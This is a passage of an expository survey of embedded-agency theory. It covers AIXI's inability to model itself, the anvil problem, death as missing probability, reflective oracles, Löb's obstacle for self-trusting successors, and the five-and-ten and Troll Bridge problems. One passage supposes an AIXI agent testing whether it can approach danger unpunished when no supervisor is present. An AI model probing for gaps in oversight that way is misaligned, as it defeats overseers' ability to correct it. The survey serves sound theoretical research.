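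The gain is mostly conceptual. The paper acknowledges that a reflective oracle's arbitrary additions do not seriously harm predictions about computable worlds, because the convergence theorem and the loss bound still hold. The limit on planning is a real drawback. Agents can approach best responses, as judged by their own beliefs, if they look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. But for some choices of universal machine, an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead can fail forever in some computable environment, even though its prior includes that environment. The agents in this framework also predict their own actions, so they can treat what they do as evidence about what similar agents will do.

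### The price of a shared oracle

All these results require unbounded computation and a special property. The computation is limit-computable, but the search for a reflective oracle may have to change answers it has given for a long time.

This result assumes that all the players use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can disagree. For a program that never outputs anything, one oracle could give a probability of 0.2 that the output is 1, and another could give 0.9. A strategy that depends on one oracle's answers may not be in the class that a player with the other oracle considers, in which case the players' priors no longer contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is least plausible for strangers with opposed interests,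 who have the most reason to be unpredictable.

Two players who each approximate the same oracle, rather than sharing it, can hold different answers to the same query. If both run Leike and colleagues' algorithm but one has a faster computer, they could be at different stages of the search. Their answers to any given query will eventually agree, but neither player can tell when.

A faster computer helps a player predict weaker opponents. If the opponent looks back ten rounds, a player with a longer memory can learn the pattern and exploit it, and a player with enough time can simulate an opponent who has less. But a program that runs another program in full and then chooses a reply takes longer than the program it runs, so two players can't fully simulate each other, however fast their computers are.

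## Can a Bayesian agent model a world that contains itself?

Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict rivals as complex as themselves, so in principle they can also predict themselves. AIXI does not model itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees a screen, presses buttons and may consider every possible game, but never has to think about the player. Nothing in the game can alter how the player thinks. A robot running AIXI would be in a different position, because its processor would be part of its environment and could be altered by it.

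### Two gaps in AIXI's picture of the world

AIXI is not computable, so it can't be among its own hypotheses. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same problem. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for up to $t$ steps per move. Bensinger (2014) points out in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXItl is itself a computation of size roughly $t \cdot 2^l$, so it is far too large to be one of those programs. If $l$ is 1,000, it is too large by a factor of about $10^{301}$. A faster computer would allow larger values of $l$ and $t$, but the agent would then exceed the size limit on its hypotheses by even more.

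The other gap is in how AIXI plans. Its equation takes a maximum over every future action, which assumes that AIXI will always choose the best one. No hypothesis about the environment can therefore include a change in how the agent chooses. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." This gap would remain even if AIXI were on its own list of hypotheses.

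Wyeth illustrates the second gap with Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it do things it never decided to do. AIXI could experience this a hundred times and still go back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

### The anvil problem

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Anvil Problem*, that both agents would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can model an outside event changing its own computation.

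AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own computation stops, but it does consider histories in which its observations end. As a reader's comment on *The Problem with AIXI* notes, some programs loop forever without printing anything more. The common claim that AIXI believes it is immortal is therefore slightly wrong.

Bensinger presents the dispute as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. He doubts that AIXI would expect even the dark screen, because each of its past observations was followed by another. A program that predicts this past and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra code to recognise the anvil. If that code takes 50 bits, the program has about $10^{-15}$ of the weight of the same program without it, and nothing AIXI sees before the anvil lands can change the ratio. Bensinger compares expecting the observations to stop to seeing only numbers and predicting that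 the next item will be the word "pineapple".

This argument assumes that the ending must be a special exception. A program could instead simulate the laboratory and print whatever signal is in the camera cable. When the anvil destroys the cable, the program might print blanks forever, or search for the missing cable forever and print nothing. Either of these programs could be shorter, depending on the universal machine.

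Xia's main proposal is to train AIXI by having a supervisor lower its reward whenever it picks up the anvil. Because AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, it would soon learn to leave anvils alone without having to understand why. Bensinger replies that supervisors can punish only the dangers they recognise. A mild punishment for approaching a cliff may also fail to outweigh the possibility of a large reward at the bottom. And AIXI may notice that it is punished only when someone presses a button, which would give it good reason to test whether it can approach the edge unpunished when nobody is there to press it.

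One of Bensinger's readers imagined AIXI running on machines in several cities, all sharing data. After smashing one machine, the agent could no longer see or act in that city, and it could learn to expect the same result from smashing the others. Another reader objected that AIXI would have no way to tell these machines from helpful allies. That may matter little in practice, since an agent that protects its most useful allies would protect itself.

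Defenders add that children survive in much the same way, protected by pain and watchful parents long before they know anything about brains. Bensinger accepts the comparison but considers this dependence a serious limitation, because an agent that relies on supervision can't use its intelligence on dangers its supervisors haven't thought of. Such an agent would also be bad at improving itself. In a discussion of *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, one commenter argues that if someone connected AIXItl's output to its own source code, it would remain AIXItl for one step and then very probably replace itself with something useless, because it has no good model of what rewriting its code does. The commenter adds that any agent without detailed knowledge of its situation would have this problem.

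### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give AIXI's attitude to death an exact form. A percept is an observation together with its reward. Since some programs stop printing, the probabilities that a hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the possible next percepts $e$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues define the shortfall as the probability of death:

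$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

If the only possible percepts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the agent has a 10% chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state in which the reward is always zero, even though nobody specified that reward in its design.

Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change which action is best, but it can here because death's implicit reward stays at 0. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can earn 0.6 at every step by staying alive. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying alive earns −0.4 per step while death still earns 0, so the agent seeks death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became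 capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, grows more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely. One gives it a 10% chance of dying at every step, and the other predicts the same percepts but no chance of dying. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.9.

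| Steps survived | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the risky hypothesis | 50% | 37% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| Estimated chance of dying at the next step | 5% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.05% |

Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero whatever the true risk. The agent has updated correctly, although they call the result counterintuitive. If half of such agents live in risky worlds, 99.5% of those still alive after 50 steps are in safe ones. But the few survivors in risky worlds are just as confident that they are safe, and only their deaths could prove them wrong.

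An agent can keep believing that an action is dangerous if it never takes that action. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps sees no evidence that jumping is harmless, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

So AIXI can avoid an anvil without any model of itself, provided that its prior gives enough probability to the anvil being fatal and its rewards are positive. This doesn't help the robot in the radioactive room, whose percepts keep arriving while its actions go wrong. Wyeth and Hutter devised a version for that case, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it recomputes the actions it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference between those and what its body did to the environment. It can then learn that radiation, or an engineer's probe, interferes with its choices.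 Engineers could teach it this with small, harmless interventions before it met an anvil. However, it still treats its choosing as happening outside the world.

### Joint AIXI

A more direct approach is to stop giving actions special treatment. Wyeth once believed that this solved the problem. AIXI applies its prior only to percepts and takes its actions as given. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define and analyse, applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole history, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, so that the same hypotheses explain what the agent does and what it sees. To judge an action, it adds that action to the history and predicts the next percept:

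$$\xi(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_i w_i(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t)\;\nu_i(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ given the history so far, including the action $a_t$. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's actions well gains weight, so it has more influence on the agent's predictions about the world. The agent can therefore learn about its environment from its own behaviour, which AIXI can't do.

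But joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising expected reward, not by drawing them from its own forecasts. The process that produces the history is therefore not among its hypotheses, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find useful guarantees about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Wyeth and Hutter use one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as the reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the probability it gives to the percepts so far never falls below the prior weight of the copying program. For joint AIXI, they prove that some infinite sequence of actions makes this probability tend to zero, so its total logarithmic loss on the percepts grows without limit. The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter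 and Vaibhav Gavane that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior can fail to learn that every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it.

Normalising joint AIXI's forecasts fixes the problem. This means dividing each forecast by their sum, so that they add up to one. If joint AIXI gives the correct digit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong digit 0.01, the normalised forecast for the correct digit is 0.6/0.61, or 98%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalised forecasts of the true percept approach certainty in every deterministic environment of the usual class, as long as the percepts keep coming, and even if an adversary picks the actions. So on the bad sequences, joint AIXI does learn that the wrong digit won't appear, but it keeps giving probability to hypotheses on which nothing comes next, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's death.

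Normalising also removes the agent's only way to represent the end of its observations. Nobody has shown that normalising works in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't.

The bad sequences come from an adversary, but joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it is an open question whether it would ever produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore have not shown that the agent itself fails in the copying environment. The bad sequences can't be computable, since the Solomonoff prior learns every computable sequence. Joint AIXI might still produce one, because its choices may not be computable either.

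Wyeth and Hutter also mention a different mixture. Its hypotheses still cover actions and percepts together, but they gain weight only by predicting percepts, not actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every history at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's, so it learns the copying environment under any actions.

### Learning one part of a pattern

In the copying environment, the percepts follow a simple rule, but a hypothesis about the whole history must also predict the actions, and a hypothesis that gets the percepts right may still lose most of its weight by predicting the actions badly. A hypothesis that predicted percepts by the copying rule and actions exactly as the mixture does would avoid this loss. The ordinary Solomonoff prior contains no such hypothesis, because no program can approximate the predictions it would make from below.

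With a reflective oracle, the mixture's own forecasts can be part of a hypothesis. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to show that the reflective mixture can compete with a strategy that specifies only part of the process generating the data. For copying, the argument takes two lines. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the hypothesis just described. The mixture $\xi$ gives the history at least $w$ times the probability that this hypothesis does, and the hypothesis gives every percept a probability of one:

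$$\prod_t \xi(a_t \mid \text{past})\;\xi(e_t \mid \text{past}, a_t) \;\ge\; w \prod_t \xi(a_t \mid \text{past})$$

The factors for the actions cancel, so the mixture loses at most $\log(1/w)$ in total on the percepts, whatever the agent does. Kusum's guarantee also covers partial rules that involve chance, the case that normalising does not settle. Chiang and Wyeth draw a similar contrast in *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior* for experts that forecast only some of the time. The ordinary prior can exploit such experts only weakly.

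### Agents that predict their own choices

Reflective oracles were originally meant to let an agent model a world that contains it. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, introduces them with the case of an environment that contains the Solomonoff inductor trying to predict it. Reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers proposed the same year, chooses actions as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. The agent can itself be run as such a program, so some of its hypotheses describe worlds that contain it. Reflective AIXI is also limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

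Elliot Catt and colleagues closed the other gap in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions instead of planning them. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy, which serves as its self-model. For each action available now, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. The special property is realizability applied to the agent itself, which means the policies in its self-model must include an optimal one. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective oracles readily supply one.

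Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI learns to act well also assumes that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", a condition that Wyeth considers inscrutable and close to assuming the conclusion. Wyeth shows how it can fail with an example from Appel. An agent that swims well is on an island and wants to reach a better one. The better island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes that it will act well later, which is also why the robot goes back into the radioactive room.

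In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) replace the disputed condition with random exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one, which lets it discover that an action it had rated poorly works well. They prove that its performance eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy.

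But if one of an agent's ten possible actions is always to drop an anvil on itself, and the agent explores once in 10,000 steps, it will drop the anvil after about 100,000 steps on average, no matter how well it understands the danger. The theorem still holds, because a dead agent has no better policy.

Kim and Lee's main result concerns an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment. For each possible action, it predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, based on how similar choices turned out before. It is the first "model-free" agent with a proof of near-optimal performance in such general environments. AIQI still faces the problem of modelling itself, and in a purer form, because the reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does next, which depends on its own predictions. Its hypotheses must therefore include the correct forecast of rewards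 under its own behaviour, and Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to guarantee this. AIQI can also go wrong if it learns from someone else's behaviour. For example, if it had only watched a poor swimmer drown, it would conclude that jumping into the water is fatal.

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a single mixture for actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but with a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises only over the current action and predicts its later actions. The nuclear robot could then learn that its later actions go wrong in certain rooms, and would count this against entering them. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a single mixture gives the same probabilities as Self-AIXI's separate mixtures, up to a constant factor. An agent that starts out treating itself as separate from the world can therefore learn that it isn't, and the reverse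 is also possible.

To act well, this agent needs to trust itself, which for Wyeth means giving nearly all its belief to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own actual policy. Wyeth offered a proof that, in a deterministic environment, enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, even if it doesn't initially believe that its policy is optimal. Wyeth later wrote that the proof is broken. The agent may underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't normally take, and Wyeth no longer thinks the theorem is true as stated.

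### Putting the agent inside its hypotheses

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole "universe", including the agent itself. The agent's beliefs about itself and the rest of the world can therefore affect each other from the start, and a prior that favours short programs connects them. Describing two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one agent and specifying that the universe contains two copies takes little more than 1,000. The agent therefore starts out expecting that others may resemble it. These agents need a grain of truth that covers their own way of learning and choosing, which the reflective universal inductor provides.

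Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the memory tape of the machine that computes the universe. It has no protected channel for actions or observations, and the universe can overwrite it like any other data, so an anvil needs no special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the point of view of a superintelligent designer, who considers the universe from outside and picks an agent to put in it. The designer is still a dualistic agent, and a real agent can't view the universe from outside.

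### From physics to observations

Orseau and Ring's model is the only one of these in which the agent isn't told which symbols are its actions and which are its percepts. A real agent would have to work this out. Suppose an agent is one of two identical robots in a building, one facing a red door and the other a blue one. It has a complete physical description of the building, which includes the position of every atom but not which robot is the agent. The agent needs a further claim, such as that its observations are the signals in the left robot's camera cable. Demski and Garrabrant, following Bensinger, call this a bridging hypothesis, and describe an agent with three parts: what it knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridge between the two.

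AIXI has a fixed rule for connecting its experiences to the world, which Bensinger calls a "bridge axiom": the agent's experiences are the output of whichever program is true. Defenders can reply that the program may simulate an entire universe and then pick out one camera cable. Picking one of a billion cables takes only about 30 bits, so AIXI can learn where its observations come from. But it can't learn where its thinking happens, because its choices are not part of any program's output.

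An agent with an adjustable bridge could adopt the hypothesis that its reasoning is the activity of a certain chip. It could test this safely, for instance by letting engineers slow the chip slightly and checking whether its own thinking slowed too. After that, it would need no special rule about death, because ordinary physics predicts what an anvil does to a chip and the bridge turns this into a prediction about the agent. A hypothesis in which the agent stops would therefore no longer need 50 extra bits.

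Nobody has shown that this proposal works as a prior. Bensinger concedes that it is informal and may have flaws that only a mathematical version would reveal. Demski and Garrabrant wonder whether it has the right structure, since babies don't seem to learn by first imagining a universe from no particular point of view and then looking for themselves in it.

Kosoy and Appel propose infra-Bayesian physicalism as a mathematical account of how an agent can model a world that contains itself. Kosoy discusses it in AXRP episode 14 (2022). Its hypotheses describe both the physical world and the results of computations, including the agent's own program. A formal rule determines which computations a given world is running, and the agent is located wherever the world runs the agent's program. Like the rest of infra-Bayesianism, this approach departs from ordinary Bayesian reasoning and weakens the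 realizability assumption without removing it.

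## Can a Bayesian agent trust its future reasoning and weigh its own choices?

An agent that models a world containing itself needs beliefs about what it will think later and what it is about to do. These beliefs can keep it from making a better choice, as they did with Appel's swimmer.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should defer to their own later opinions. If $P_0$ stands for the agent's probabilities today and $P_1$ for its probabilities tomorrow, the reflection principle is

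$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = x) = x$$

Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the agent might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The agent with the drawer of coins gives "bent" a probability of 0.1 and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.54. Heads would raise the probability of "bent" to 1/6 and tails would lower it to about 0.02, so the weighted average is 0.1.

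The principle holds here because the agent knows that it will see the result correctly and apply Bayes' rule to it. Suppose instead that the agent knows there is an even chance that a fault will make its memory record heads whatever happens, and knows that it will believe the record anyway. If the record shows heads, the agent will give "bent" a probability of 1/6 tomorrow. Today, allowing for the fault, it should give "bent" a probability of only 0.12 given a record of heads. Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book argument, but any loss here comes from a fault that the agent foresees, and ignoring the fault today would not prevent the loss.

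For some sentences, no agent can satisfy the principle. Let $L$ be the sentence "tomorrow I will give $L$ a probability below one half". If the agent thinks this might happen, then its probability for $L$ given that it happens is one, but the principle requires it to be below one half. If the agent is sure it won't happen, then it gives $L$ probability zero today but expects to give it at least one half tomorrow, which also violates the principle. More computing power doesn't help. An agent that knew it would update correctly would satisfy the principle, so no agent can know that it will update its probability for $L$ correctly.

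A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects to set on a given later day. Conditional on the later price being above 80 cents, its price today is at least about 80 cents. The theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at 80 cents with a gradual one, which avoids the problem posed by sentences like $L$. Like the inductor's other guarantees, these hold only in the long run.

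### Löb's theorem and the successor

Trust is harder for an agent that acts only on proofs. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true", it can already prove $S$. With $\Box S$ for "$S$ has a proof", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box S \to S) \to \Box S$$

This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$", and add "not $S$" as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that $S$ has no proof in arithmetic, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "not $S$" leads to a contradiction, arithmetic proves $S$.

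In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for an agent considering whether to build a better version of itself. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving in arithmetic that the action is safe, and its successor would be faster but follow the same rule. If the agent could work out every action the successor would take, it would hardly need the successor. It therefore has to argue in general terms that any action the successor takes will be safe, because the successor will have proved it safe.

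The argument fails at the word "therefore". For each action, the agent needs to prove "if arithmetic proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that arithmetic already proves safe. An agent that could do it for every action could also prove that every action was safe, including blowing up the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They used the term "tiling agents" for agents that can approve successors like themselves, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

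Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed. The theorem can also help two programs cooperate, if each one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.

One way around the obstacle is to give the agent an extra axiom that whatever arithmetic proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses plain arithmetic, but not one that also has the extra axiom. An agent with ten layers of such axioms can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on, so the chain ends after ten successors. In other systems, every generation can trust the next without getting weaker, but agents can then trust their successors too much. Suppose an agent only has to make sure that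 someone eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will ensure this, so it does nothing. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

*escaping the loebian obstacle*, an essay on LessWrong, instead proposes that an agent extend its belief that its own logic is sound to proofs that other agents find. Any agent that acts on proofs must already hold this belief, even though it can't prove it within the logic. The proposal works for a successor that acts only on proofs. But if the successor also relies on the unproved belief, for example when it builds a successor of its own, the first agent has to trust more than the successor's proofs, and the obstacle returns.

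Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof. A fixed checker could then examine each change as it arrives, so nobody would have to trust in advance everything a successor might prove. But the checker itself can't change, or at least can't approve its own replacement on the grounds that it is just as reliable.

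### Trust without proof

A Bayesian agent needs only a high probability that its successor is reliable, not a proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, though he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out to show that agents that maximise expected utility would. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it would not choose to modify that self, given the chance.

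Ordinary Bayesian agents fail this test even when they satisfy the reflection principle. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10, or 45 dollars on average. After seeing heads, an agent that updates on the result has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to commit its later self to paying, even though it trusts its later self's beliefs.

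Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does whatever it would have committed to before it saw anything, so it pays. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. If its results depend only on its outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, which leaves the agent no later decisions to trust.

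In another version, the agent chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can lead to coordination failures. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for two greens, 5 dollars for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of 4 dollars and pressing green only 2, so it may press red both times and get 5 dollars instead of 10.

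For this version, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite only one of its responses at a time, and that forcing a response is worth as much as making it freely. They also assume that the agent knows what rule it will use to choose later, though not which action the rule will pick, and that coordination problems don't arise. Most importantly, they assume that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best response it could force on itself now, so it has no reason to force one. They admit that this is a lot to assume, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

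*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript, weakens this assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, its preference for rewriting itself is also at most $\varepsilon$. For an agent that repeatedly faces similar decisions and learns from the results, the average preference for rewriting tends to zero. One version of the proof requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent, and another requires the agent to keep trying every combination of responses, though less and less often. The average can tend to zero even if the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because these make up only 20 of the first million rounds. The manuscript also keeps the limit of one response per rewrite, so it doesn't cover an agent that could replace its whole program.

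Researchers have tried to use a logical inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research project, mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat that treats utility as a known function of the agent's actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* relies on a conditional form of self-trust that it describes as "emphatically false in general" but that might hold under a special condition. In both cases, the difficulty is determining what the agent should expect from an action it isn't going to take.

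### Five dollars or ten

To find the expected utility of an action, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given that action. By the definition of conditional probability, this is

$$P(o \mid A) = \frac{P(o \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, both numbers on the right are zero, so the ratio and the expected utility are undefined. This problem is hard to avoid because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code should also know which action it will take. It would then have no expected utilities for the other actions.

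An agent that gets a definite answer can do worse. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the one that describes its world. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to $x$ dollars and taking the 10 leads to $y$ dollars, with $x > y$. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof and the 10 otherwise. None of its choices could make the 10 worth less than the 5, so one would expect it to find no such proof. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

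1. Suppose $S$ has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of $S$ is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so "if it takes the 10 it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true. Arithmetic can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only facts about the two programs.
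6. By Löb's theorem, $S$ has a proof.
7. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true, including the statement that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and it doesn't take the 10 because of the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer makes the mistake more likely, and experience can't correct it, because the agent never finds out what it would have got by taking the 10.

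The program slightly favors the 5, since it takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and takes the 10 only by default. An agent that looks at short proofs first and accepts any proof about the results of its actions gets this simple problem right, because it is easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But if we replace the world's program with a complicated one that does the same thing, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

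No real agent can be sure that its hardware will work, and this uncertainty makes the expected utility of each action defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, which is worth 5. Turning right would be worth 10, but the agent would do it only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would crash, which is worth −100. Given that it turns right, its expected utility is therefore −100, so it keeps turning left. The calculation is correct, but the agent has confused what a right turn would indicate about its circuits with what the turn would cause.

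### Troll Bridge

Spurious proofs depend on the agent being able to prove that it won't take some action. A "chicken rule" blocks them by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If its logic is consistent, the agent can then never prove that it won't take an action. In the probabilistic version, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero.

Eisenstat found a problem that defeats this rule. It began as a reply to Garrabrant's conjecture about using proof lengths to decide what would happen if an agent acted differently. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an early mathematical form of the problem, which Demski later presented as a story called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the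 bridge and the agent loses 10 instead.

In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent. An agent that acts only on proofs understandably refuses to cross, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent. A Bayesian agent ought to do better, because it could give inconsistency a probability of, say, one in a thousand and calculate that crossing is worth 9.98 on average.

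Suppose the agent is certain of everything its logic proves. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

Let $B$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose $B$ has a proof. The agent is then certain of $B$, so its expected utility is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. It would then cross only if its probability of crossing was zero, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So if $B$ has a proof, $B$ is true. The agent's logic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem $B$ has a proof. The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays.

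The agent would stay even if the explosion reduced its score by only a millionth of a point, because crossing would then have an expected utility of minus a millionth. So it isn't weighing a small risk against a large gain. Yet the bridge would be safe for an agent that crossed because it expected to benefit.

The argument carries over from proofs to probabilities because its only assumption about the agent's probabilities is that anything the agent has proved gets probability 1. The agent doesn't need to be logically omniscient, but it does have to find this proof eventually. An agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the bridge every day might cross safely for years, collecting 10 points each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

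Some readers have found the agent's reasoning sane, because it knows that it would cross the bridge only if its logic had gone wrong, and so it had better not cross. Demski replies that a chess player can't tell whether a move is insane before working out its consequences, and may reject a good move by assuming from the start that only a mad player would make it. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't expect such cases to be common, and uses them to test theories of choice.

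### Exploration and commitment

Kim and Lee added random exploration to Self-AIXI. It would also make the agent in the five-and-ten problem sometimes take the 10 and learn what it pays. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The job pays 100, and the agent could steal goods worth 50. If it steals only at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, and the agent learns that a guard who steals earns 150. But the interviewer won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal, so that policy earns nothing. Random trials show the agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly, and other people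 may respond differently to actions they can predict.

In the bridge problem, the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason and punishes it, so the proof works much as before. A simple learning program that never reasons about proofs can get across if it starts out optimistic enough. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and every explosion confirms its low estimate of crossing. Randomising more often doesn't help, since the troll can treat every random crossing the same way. Dropping the chicken rule makes the spurious proofs possible again.

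Updateless policies work well when other people can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
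|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Never show a card | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

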